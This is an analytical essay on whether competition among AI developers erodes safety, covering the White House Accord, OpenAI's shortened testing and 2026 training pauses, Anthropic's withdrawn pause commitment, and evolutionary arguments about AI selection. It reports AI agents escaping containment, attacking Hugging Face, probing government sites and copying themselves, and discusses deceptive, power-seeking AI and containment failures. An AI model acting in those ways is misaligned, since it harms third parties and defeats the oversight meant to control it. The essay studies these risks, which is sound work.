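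Competition law is another obstacle. Gan notes that US guidance judges qualifying joint research and standard-setting case by case instead of banning them outright. He argues that regulators could treat agreements on safety and research speed differently from agreements on prices or output. Even if they did, an exemption from competition law could still be harmful.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding" and praised for its "tremendous self-policing". Each company promised four layers of control:

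- internal checks on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as hacking and biological weapons;
- an internal team that makes sure the checks work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of its board that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The Accord has no penalties, though it states that turning its steps into law may make sense later. According to Basu, Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

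Reuters reported in December that the six companies had agreed to set up their safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start work before anyone has settled the standards they should use to judge the companies. These deadlines make the promises easier to check, but a company that misses one faces no stated punishment, only embarrassment and the White House's anger.

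The Accord meets few of the requirements of an enforced floor. It is voluntary, and it covers the leading American developers but none of their Chinese rivals. In Gan's model, it also leaves each company's incentive to race essentially unchanged, because it sets no limit on speed. Making the four layers compulsory would not change that.

Audits could still reduce the danger by improving safety work, but the companies in Gan's model respond by racing harder. Suppose audits made safety research 25 per cent more productive. If the companies kept their old pace, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. Instead they raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 61 per cent, and the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Revesz similarly expected states to respond to minimum pollution standards by competing in other ways.

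Gan also argues that a voluntary pledge on speed would fail, since each company would gain by breaking it. But he assumes that companies cannot react when a rival speeds up. If they could, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pledge might hold when the danger was great enough and each company quickly learned what the others were doing. The Accord's auditors might provide that information, but the Accord doesn't require anyone to publish their findings. If auditors report only to a company's own board, their findings give that company's rivals no reason to slow down.

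By November, Amodei was asking for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Amodei has also suggested the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, as a model for the regulator. The speed limits and pacing would supply what Gan finds missing from the Accord, but an American law would bind Chinese companies only in what they sold in the United States. The White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help each country learn of the other's accidents but would set no minimum standard for either. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law limiting the speed of AI development.

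## What have AI companies done under competition?

AI companies have had no legal limit on their speed, so they have mostly decided for themselves how careful to be while competing hard for customers, staff and investors. Their conduct is the most direct evidence on whether competition erodes safety in AI, but it is easy to misread, because a company can lower a standard for many reasons and can always blame competition.

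### What would count as evidence

Four things together would show that competition had lowered a company's safety standard:

- *A fall.* The company did less for safety than before, or promised less.
- *A rival's move.* A competitor had released a product, cut its own safeguards or come closer to the lead.
- *Influence.* Documents, witnesses or a sudden change of plan show that the rival's move affected the decision.
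- *No better explanation.* A company without rivals would probably not have done the same thing, for example to save money or because testing had become quicker.

The timing of a safety decision shortly after a rival's launch is, on its own, weak evidence that the launch influenced it. Suppose a company's rivals together release an important model about once a month, at random times. The chance that at least one of these releases fell in the month before any given decision is 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent. Most safety decisions would therefore come within a month after a rival's launch, even if the launches had no effect on them.

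A pause is evidence against the race argument only if the company gave something up by pausing, had rivals close enough to benefit, and could have carried on.

### Six months, then days

In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given testers only days to assess its models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the article, testing had also become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* contrasts these few days with the six months OpenAI allowed for GPT-4 in 2023.

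A few days later, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. Some of the cut may therefore reflect quicker tests and smaller changes between models. But automation helps less when testers don't yet know what to look for, and it doesn't explain why people involved thought the work had become less thorough.

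OpenAI also had much stronger rivals by then. When it tested GPT-4, no other company had released a comparable model. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best at a far lower price. About a week later, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". His remark is good evidence that a rival's launch changed OpenAI's timetable, but not that OpenAI shortened safety tests to release models sooner. It could instead have dropped features or moved staff from other projects. Competition probably contributed to the cut, but the published accounts don't show how much.

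### Safety documents that came late

When developers release a model, they usually publish a *system card* or *model card*, which describes the model's risks and how they tested it. OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025, days after Altman's remark. OpenAI published the system card on 25 February. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March, calling it experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later.

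The deep research launch fits the test fairly well, because it followed a rival's release and a public promise to speed up. But a company can test a model fully and still be slow to write up the results. The delay mainly harmed outsiders, who could not check the results before people began using the product.

Failing to disclose an accident is even weaker evidence that competition erodes safety. Fortune reported in September 2026 that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that OpenAI had not disclosed it. A company with no competitors would also have been reluctant to publicise the incident.

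### A right to respond to careless rivals

In its April 2025 update, OpenAI also wrote that it might "adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change in requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

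Whether a second unprotected system adds much risk depends on the danger. Suppose 100 people want help with a biological attack, and 60 of them can get it from a rival's model. If OpenAI weakened its own safeguards, its model could help at most 40 more. But if the danger is that an AI agent will escape its developer's control, a rival's unprotected system doesn't reduce the risk from OpenAI's, so having two such systems is more dangerous than having one.

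OpenAI's rule requires it to stay more protective than the rival. If two companies both followed such a rule, neither could undercut the other, so a third would have to start the decline. But if OpenAI's safeguards scored 80 out of 100 and a careless rival's scored 40, the rule could let OpenAI fall to 41. Its standard would then depend on the least careful developer at the frontier.

The clause fails the first part of the test because OpenAI did not lower any safeguard by adopting it. But it is OpenAI's own description of how it might behave in a race to the bottom. Anthropic had already reserved a similar right in its earlier policies.

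Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that in the same update OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, and moved persuasion out of the framework to its rules on how people may use its products. OpenAI did not mention rivals as a reason, so it may have narrowed this safety policy for reasons unrelated to competition.

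### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out the safeguards required for each level of dangerous ability in a model. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell too far behind. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause.

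Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed that commitment. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress toward them, but does not promise to meet them.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change:

- Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act.
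- Governments had come to care more about competitiveness and growth than about safety.
- One company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. A RAND report had described the highest standard of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

In its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic called the underlying difficulty a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic thus used the selection version of the race argument to justify giving up a rule to avoid losing its place, which is the kind of choice the incentive version predicts.

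An appendix lists what it will do in three situations:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary |
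| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix contains no promise to delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is the situation the race argument describes.

Anthropic's promise became weaker, but its conduct changed less, because it kept its existing safeguards and said in April 2026 that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. No particular rival had forced the change. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

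This case has more evidence of competition's influence than any of the earlier ones. Firstpost reports that Anthropic gave "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons. According to Semafor, an executive told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The appendix is further evidence, since Anthropic promises to delay if it has a clear lead but not if careless rivals are close.

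Anthropic's other reasons for the change are also plausible. Two weeks earlier, it had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. A company without rivals would have faced the same uncertainty and technical obstacles, but it could have waited for better tests and security. Competition therefore seems to be part of the explanation, even though Anthropic acted on what it expected its rivals to do.

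An earlier change is harder to interpret. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to withstand, and it put the standard into effect later that month. The timing might suggest that it eased the requirement to meet a launch date. But Anthropic's stated reason was that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by employees, and it did not mention a rival.

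The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments in February 2026, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Within six months, however, OpenAI had paused some of its training, partly because of a promise it had made.

### Why OpenAI paused

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework committed the company to pausing development at that point, and that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

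On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company described "great cost and delays" from moving research to more secure systems. Monitoring also took extra computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models used.

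The second pause also followed a containment failure. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the controls meant to keep it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and later halted all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the wider halt to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that other agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching government websites. The pause ended on 1 October.

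The two pauses lasted about 25 days in all, counting from 20 September. If a year's head start multiplies a company's odds of winning by 2.5, as in Gan's model, losing 25 days to an equal rival lowers its chance of winning from 50 to about 48 per cent. If each month's head start instead doubles the odds, its chance falls to 36 per cent. Both figures probably overstate the loss, since some work continued.

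The pauses count against the strong claim that no company can slow down unless its rivals do. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested something close to that claim earlier in the year. Anthropic did not join OpenAI in pausing in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. The White House wasn't forcing OpenAI to stop either. Condon quotes President Trump as saying in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

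But OpenAI had strong selfish reasons to pause. Its agents had attacked another company, so carrying on unchanged could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that in August members of Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were heading towards stock market listings, and another escape could have alarmed investors.

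A shortage of computing power may also have made a pause less expensive. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to preserve capacity. A company short of capacity can sometimes use processors freed from training to serve customers.

*Private gain* may have been false in these cases, because OpenAI stood to lose more by continuing than by stopping. The pauses show that a company will slow down when its own systems embarrass and endanger it. They are much weaker evidence about *residual safety*. The first pause also delayed Astra only briefly. OpenAI had released it by 11 September, within five weeks of announcing that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities.

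### Safety cases and restricted findings

During the second pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier model before continuing to train it with reinforcement learning. Ideally, they would write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The aviation and nuclear power industries use safety cases, but OpenAI admitted that AI companies could not yet make theirs as rigorous.

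OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required reviews before a model moved from research to staff use and before release. It also reports that OpenAI had cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a system that could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI already had a safety case for its training in September, but the case wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Because OpenAI had stated this assumption, a single escape was enough to show that the argument had failed.

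OpenAI wrote the new requirement, judges whether it has been met, and could weaken it later. A harder test would be a review that delayed an important release just as a rival was about to launch a similar product.

Anthropic and OpenAI, two close rivals, also showed restraint together. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, they said they had restricted access to information about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. They said they were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

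Neither company sells ways to break encryption, though, and both rely on it to protect their own models, so they gave up little apart from prestige. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked the companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team, but their statement announced no pause. Rivals can evidently agree to keep dangerous findings to a few people, but agreeing to stop looking for them is much harder.

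### Does one company's standard raise the others'?

Anthropic has argued that competition can also raise standards. In a *race to the top*, one developer adopts a stricter safeguard and its rivals have reason to match it. Customers, employees and journalists may ask why they haven't, and regulators can see that the safeguard is practical.

In its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic counted this as a partial success. It wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy. Some companies had also introduced filters like its own to block help with biological weapons.

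The same four-part test applies in reverse, and again the order of events is easier to establish than influence. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (AGORA) records that OpenAI described its plans for a Preparedness Framework in October, in an update for the UK's AI safety summit. OpenAI (2025) dates the framework to December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic and days before another summit in Seoul.

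Governments and researchers were asking for such policies at the same time. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published for the first summit, recommended that companies set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause. The research group METR had helped develop the idea and was promoting it to companies. So all three developers might have adopted similar policies even if none had been watching the others.

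A clearer case of influence came in September 2026, when Amodei proposed pacing AI development and within a day Altman promised to admit outside evaluators.

| Standard | Anthropic | Other companies | How far it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy on catastrophic risk | September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Some laws now require one, but companies write their own |
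| Stronger filters against help with biological weapons | May 2025 | Some rivals have similar filters | Mostly the companies' own policies |
| Right to relax safeguards if rivals are careless | In its earlier policies | OpenAI, April 2025 | Allows a lower standard but does not require one |
| Pause when safeguards are not ready | Promised in 2023, withdrawn in February 2026 | OpenAI, which paused in August 2026 | Each company can change its own rule |
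| Outside evaluators with access like that of staff | September 2026 | OpenAI, within a day | Public promises |

The safeguards that spread were mostly affordable. Anthropic wrote that it had introduced its stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons at "reasonable costs", but that stricter ones might be impossible without collective action. The race argument predicts this pattern. More than one company also reserved the right to relax its safeguards, so if companies were imitating one another, imitation can weaken safeguards as well as spread them.

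OpenAI's August pause is the main exception, because it was expensive. A rule like the one Anthropic introduced in 2023 helped stop some training at OpenAI, six months after Anthropic had dropped its own version. If Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI's framework, the race to the top had a larger effect than Anthropic's own conduct suggests.

The policies bind companies only slightly more than they did in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of companies' policies, but a company can revise those conditions when they become inconvenient. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1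 million per violation. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

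## Does competition select against what people value?

When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it warned that careful developers would lose their place if they stopped while others went ahead. None of the companies' safety decisions up to late 2026 lasted long enough to test this warning. *Lasting displacement* is a claim about many rounds of competition, and most people who have examined it closely have borrowed from evolutionary biology.

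### When selection removes a value

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, some kinds must survive and multiply more than others, and offspring must resemble their parents. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that these conditions do not require genes, so they can also apply to products, companies or software. Competition can remove a value in this way if only some competitors hold it, if holding it makes them grow more slowly, and if competitors and their successors mostly keep the values they start with.

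Suppose that 90 per cent of competitors hold a value, and that holding it leaves them 2 per cent smaller at the end of each period than they would otherwise be. Holders outnumber the rest by nine to one at first, and each period multiplies that ratio by 0.98, so after *t* periods it is 9 × 0.98<sup>*t*</sup>. The decline is easy to miss at the start, since holders still have an 86 per cent share after 20 periods. After 100 periods the ratio is 1.19 to one, which gives them a 54 per cent share, and after 200 periods their share is 14 per cent.

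The result depends on the cost staying the same for a very long time:

| What happens to the cost | Holders' share after 100 periods (%) | After 200 periods (%) |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at 2 per cent | 54 | 14 |
| It vanishes after 100 periods | 54 | 54 |
| It alternates with a 2 per cent advantage every 10 periods | 90 | 90 |
| It alternates with a 2 per cent advantage every 100 periods | 54 | 90 |
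| It stays at 2 per cent, but each period 1 per cent of the others adopt the value | 80 | 67 |

If the disadvantage disappears, the share stops falling but does not recover. If it keeps switching between a disadvantage and an advantage, the share hardly moves, provided that each phase is short. In the last row, the share settles at 50 per cent. If 2 per cent of those without the value adopted it each period, it would spread to everyone despite the disadvantage. Adoption matters for companies because they hire one another's staff and copy one another's products far more freely than animals exchange genes.

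Those who hold a value can also lose share while still growing. If competitors without the value grow by 5 per cent per period, those who hold it grow by 2.9 per cent. After 200 periods, the holders have 14 per cent of the total, but they are about 300 times as large as when they started.

### A rich world with nobody in it

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) uses the term *eudaemonic agents* for those who stay conscious and do some things for their own sake, such as making art or spending time with friends. These agents might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive, and even prosper, while other agents took an ever larger share of the universe. Bostrom would count the second outcome as a disaster too, because the other agents would use up resources that could have supported far more worthwhile lives.

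He describes two ways this could happen without a war or an accident. In the first, people copy their minds into computers, and the copies start to buy in abilities they once had themselves. A copy hands over arithmetic to a specialised module that does it more cheaply, then language, and finally decisions about its own life. More efficient rivals outcompete copies that prefer to do these things themselves. The result could be an enormously wealthy society of complex, intelligent systems in which nobody is conscious. In the second, the workers remain conscious, but those who do nothing except dull, repetitive work outcompete those who make time for humour, love and play.

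Bostrom does not predict either outcome. He wants to weaken what he calls the *Panglossian view*, that evolution can be trusted to keep producing better forms of life because it has done so before. He concedes that mental abilities might work best in roughly human combinations, in which case minds like ours would survive. Art and play might also last as signals, much as a peacock's tail signals health. But an advanced society might have more efficient signals, just as lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive suits.

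If people value such a life, they could use their own money to preserve it. Bostrom gives three reasons why that might fail. More efficient rivals might steal from them or get governments to pass unfair laws. People's values, or their descendants', might change. And preserving a way of life for the distant future benefits everyone who cares about it, whether or not they contribute. Suppose a million people would each give $10,000 to guarantee it, and a gift of $100 raises the chance of success by one in a million. That gift is worth one cent to the giver and $10,000 to the whole group, so nobody gives.

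Bostrom's remedy is to change which ways of life have the growth advantage. In the numerical example, a tax on those without the value would reverse the decline if it slowed their growth by more than 2 per cent. But the tax would have to apply everywhere, and Bostrom thinks that only a single highest authority could reliably impose it. Such an authority is one of the three conditions that Assadi later set out. Bostrom also mentions a possible escape through a war over resources. The two types would probably not fight as opposing camps, so some eudaemonic agents might join the winning alliance. If its members could bind themselves permanently, the inefficient ones would be safe.

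Bostrom's scenarios show that lasting displacement is possible, but he says there is no strong reason to think the future will or will not reward the traits he fears. His argument holds only if traits such as consciousness or play remain a competitive disadvantage through every later change in technology, and nobody knows whether they would.

### Breeding machines or letting them loose

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would act on AI much sooner. Many different systems exist, new ones resemble old ones, and developers copy those that do well, so Lewontin's conditions hold. Companies and armies would hand over more decisions to AI to keep up with their rivals. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will often do better. Hendrycks expected the most successful systems to be deceptive,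 hungry for power and *selfish*, by which he meant that they would spread at the expense of others, intentionally or not.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet them too, but breeders have usually killed dogs that attacked people, or stopped them from mating, so most breeds became gentle. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 defeated other models in the wild, and those people had every reason to get rid of disobedience. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive, even sycophantic. Boudry (2025) observes in *The Selfish Machine* that even a hostile government would not want a weapon that might turn on it, so international rivalry need not change this.

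Boudry and Friederich also cite aviation and nuclear power, which became safer while companies and countries competed. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to expensive legal settlements and contributed to its bankruptcy, so in that case selection worked against carelessness. But regulators enforce strict minimum safety standards in both industries, so their record mostly shows how competition works under such standards.

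The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the comparison with breeding is too comforting. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. They raise several problems even for breeders, which Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes and answers:

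- *Many people select AI systems, not only their developers.* Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published it. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers and dog owners also bred in different directions without a central plan, which makes it less likely that one dangerous type will win everywhere.
- *Later users may undo a developer's work.* A platform might favour models that keep people hooked, and a criminal might favour those that evade filters. Boudry accepts this, but blames human intentions, as with tobacco companies that made cigarettes more addictive.
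- *Breeding usually changes traits such as fur or milk, while AI developers select for intelligence, which could make a system harder to control.* Boudry replies that chess programs became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves in a game, so it is weak evidence about agents that can use the internet.

Boudry's answer about cigarettes defends his view of evolution but also supports much of the race argument. If competition spreads AI systems that harm people, it matters little to the victims whether a blind process or a profitable business selected those systems. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since breeders can select for aggression as well as gentleness.

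Breeders can also select only for traits they can detect. Müller and colleagues argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that developers must judge complex systems by their behaviour, which makes rare disasters hard to find. If a model fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem. A billion uses after release would produce about 1,000 such failures.

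*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models how accurately people have to select AI systems. Behaviour that benefits people survives only if the AI lineages that practise it gain some advantage over the others, for example because people give them more resources or restore them after a failure. Below a minimum accuracy in directing this help, selection does not favour such behaviour. Suppose helping people reduces a system's growth by 2 per cent, and people raise the growth of each system they judge helpful by 5 per cent. If their judgement is right 70 per cent of the time, helpful systems get the increase 70 per cent of the time and unhelpful ones 30 per cent. Helpful systems then gain an average of 2 percentage points over unhelpful ones, which only just offsets their lost growth, so the unhelpful systems spread if people judge any less accurately.

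Deception would reduce that accuracy. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system which deceives its developers to protect itself must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. Natural selection could be the cause only if each generation became slightly more selfish without its developers noticing and responding. They do not rule out that deception could arise suddenly in some other way.

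Both sides agree that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision could become dangerous. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral". Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which models copied themselves without permission. They compare imperfect attempts to contain such systems to antibiotics, which kill the weaker bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems helping the defenders.

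OpenAI's agents have since escaped their controls more than once, but evolution would require copies that vary, survive and make further copies over many generations. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure how close a system is to that point. People may also lose control more gradually. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will at first decide which systems get computing power, but that as AI designs more of its successors, the traits of later systems will depend more on which earlier ones were good at designing and spreading descendants.

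Boudry and Friederich make the stronger case about selfishness as long as people control which systems developers copy. Their case is less reassuring about *residual safety*, because the people in control may have little reason to select for it.

### How farming replaced foraging

Assadi gives the spread of agriculture as an actual case of lasting displacement. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so it supported more people. When growing populations fought over territory, the farmers tended to win. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming, and over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer.

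A small advantage in population growth would have been enough for farmers to outnumber foragers. If farmers began as 1 per cent of the population and their annual growth rate was 0.1 percentage points higher than the foragers', they would make up half the population after about 4,600 years and 99 per cent after about 9,200.

Farming appears to have made people less healthy. Assadi cites work by the anthropologists Patricia Lambert and Clark Larsen for the claim that early farmers suffered more malnutrition and disease than foragers. Skeletons are imperfect evidence, because a long illness can mark the bones while a quick death often leaves no trace. But if the claim is right, competition spread a way of life that greatly increased the population and left most people worse off.

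Assadi rejects the writer Jared Diamond's description of farming as the worst mistake in human history, because nobody decided that humanity would farm. A band of foragers could refuse to farm, but it could not stop its neighbours from farming, outnumbering it and taking its land. To preserve foraging, people across whole continents would have had to agree not to farm and enforce that agreement, which was impossible with the technology of the time. They would also have had to foresee the results of farming. Some families may have chosen to plant crops to make their next meal more secure, without choosing the long-term results.

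The case is better evidence of lasting displacement than of *serious net loss*. Foraging never recovered its place, but farming eventually made cities, writing and modern medicine possible. Assadi's definition of an evolutionary future leaves open whether the result is bad. He also calls competition only a plausible explanation of how farming spread.

Dafoe gave a more recent example in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Japan's rulers restricted gun-making and kept most foreigners out for about two centuries. In 1853 an American naval officer, Matthew Perry, arrived with steamships, demanded trade, and said he would return the next year with more ships. Japan went through a political revolution and then industrialised rapidly. The sea had protected Japan's isolation only until foreign ships became powerful enough to overcome that barrier. But Japan abandoned the policy in response to a threat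 and survived as a nation, so this case is closer to the incentive version than to the fate of the foragers.

### Why displacement may be hard to see now

Modern societies keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, and constitutions and religions founded long ago still shape people's lives, but Assadi doubts that this shows selection has stopped. When technology changes quickly, a practice may lose its advantage before it has time to spread everywhere. In the farming example, if the advantage had reversed every 50 years, the farmers' share would never have risen much above 1 per cent. If technology eventually stops changing, selection could continue until the advantageous institutions had spread everywhere.

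Assadi's explanation is limited because rapid change protects a value only if it also changes whether that value is a handicap. Steam power, electricity and computers made very different skills useful, but in all three periods a country that spent a tenth of its income on things that did nothing for its growth or defence would have had less to invest. The explanation can cover such spending only if the spending sometimes helped the country, or if other differences between countries mattered much more.

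The speed of reproduction also matters. Fifty years is about two human generations, which is too short for much selection among families, and perhaps among countries. Software can go through thousands of generations in that time. AI could therefore make selection faster than the technological changes that now disrupt it.

### Two centuries of rising welfare

Over the last two centuries, companies and countries competed fiercely, yet people came to live much longer, earn more and enjoy more political freedom. We would expect the opposite if competition destroyed what people value. Dafoe calls this a common objection to value erosion, and it is a strong one because it draws on whole societies over a long period instead of a few chosen examples.

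Bostrom gives two reasons not to rely on a good record. The first is that past progress may have been luck. If life on 99.9 per cent of planets died out before producing anyone who could think about the question, everyone who did think about it would live on one of the remaining planets and see a history of success. This argument applies best to the very long history of life. It is a weak reason to discount the progress of the last 200 years, because people would still have been here to ask the question if their wages had stayed low.

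His second reason is that the causes of progress may not last. Average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population. If the economy grows by 3 per cent a year and the population by 1 per cent, average income doubles in about 35 years. Many people now have fewer children than they could support, and no human population can double in a month. Digital minds could copy themselves far faster than humans can reproduce, and unless something limited the copying, their average income would fall until they could no longer afford to make more copies. Settling space would not solve this, because even expansion at the speed of light would add resources much more slowly than unlimited copying would add minds.

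Dafoe focuses on why competition roughly served the interests of ordinary people for about 200 years. Industrial machines made their work more productive, and later economies depended on workers who were educated and free. A country that wanted wealth and power needed these people and their support. Dafoe adds that earlier technological revolutions, including the spread of farming, had not obviously improved life. If AI replaces human work more than it makes that work valuable, and governments come to need their citizens less, competition could stop serving ordinary people's interests.

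He replies that the historical record shows competition improving people's lives when the competitors need them to be healthy, educated and willing. That is plausible, but economic usefulness cannot be the whole explanation for how well a society treats its members. Workers also formed unions and won the vote, often against the wishes of employers and governments who were competing hard. And rich countries spend heavily on retired people, who contribute little to production, partly because the retired can vote and partly because younger people care about them and expect to grow old themselves.

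### If growth no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, develops a similar worry in detail. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote, buy things and complain, and partly because these systems depend on human work and cooperation. A government that mistreats everyone may lose tax revenue, and its soldiers may refuse orders. As AI takes over the work of employees, officials and soldiers, these systems depend less on people, and people's votes and complaints have less influence.

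Competition discourages companies and states from limiting their use of AI. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI does better has higher costs than its rivals, and a state that insists on human decisions may act too slowly. People's loss of influence in one area also spreads to others. Companies that no longer need many workers can spend their wealth on lobbying for laws that suit them, and a government funded by taxes on those companies has less reason to listen to voters. All of this can happen without any AI system disobeying or seeking power.

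The comparison with breeding depends on customers, voters and regulators having the money and authority to influence which AI systems spread. If most people lose their wages, and AI systems do much of the buying and selling for companies, people's preferences will have less influence. The public could lose control of the systems collectively even if each one obeyed its owner perfectly.

One objection is that people could live on what they own. Someone with shares in AI companies would grow richer as AI did more of the work. But many people own almost nothing, and those who do own property depend on courts and police to protect it. Bostrom points out that they could lose it through theft or unfair laws. Governments could share the income from AI more widely, but they would have to do so while ordinary people still had the power to insist on it.

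Another objection is that well-behaved AI advisers would warn people in time. A warning would not be enough if each company and country still gained by going ahead. But good advisers might also help rivals negotiate and verify an agreement, so the argument still depends on the premises of *no mutual restraint* and *no enforced floor*. It also depends on AI replacing nearly all useful human work. If customers still wanted human teachers, nurses or performers, people would keep some bargaining power.

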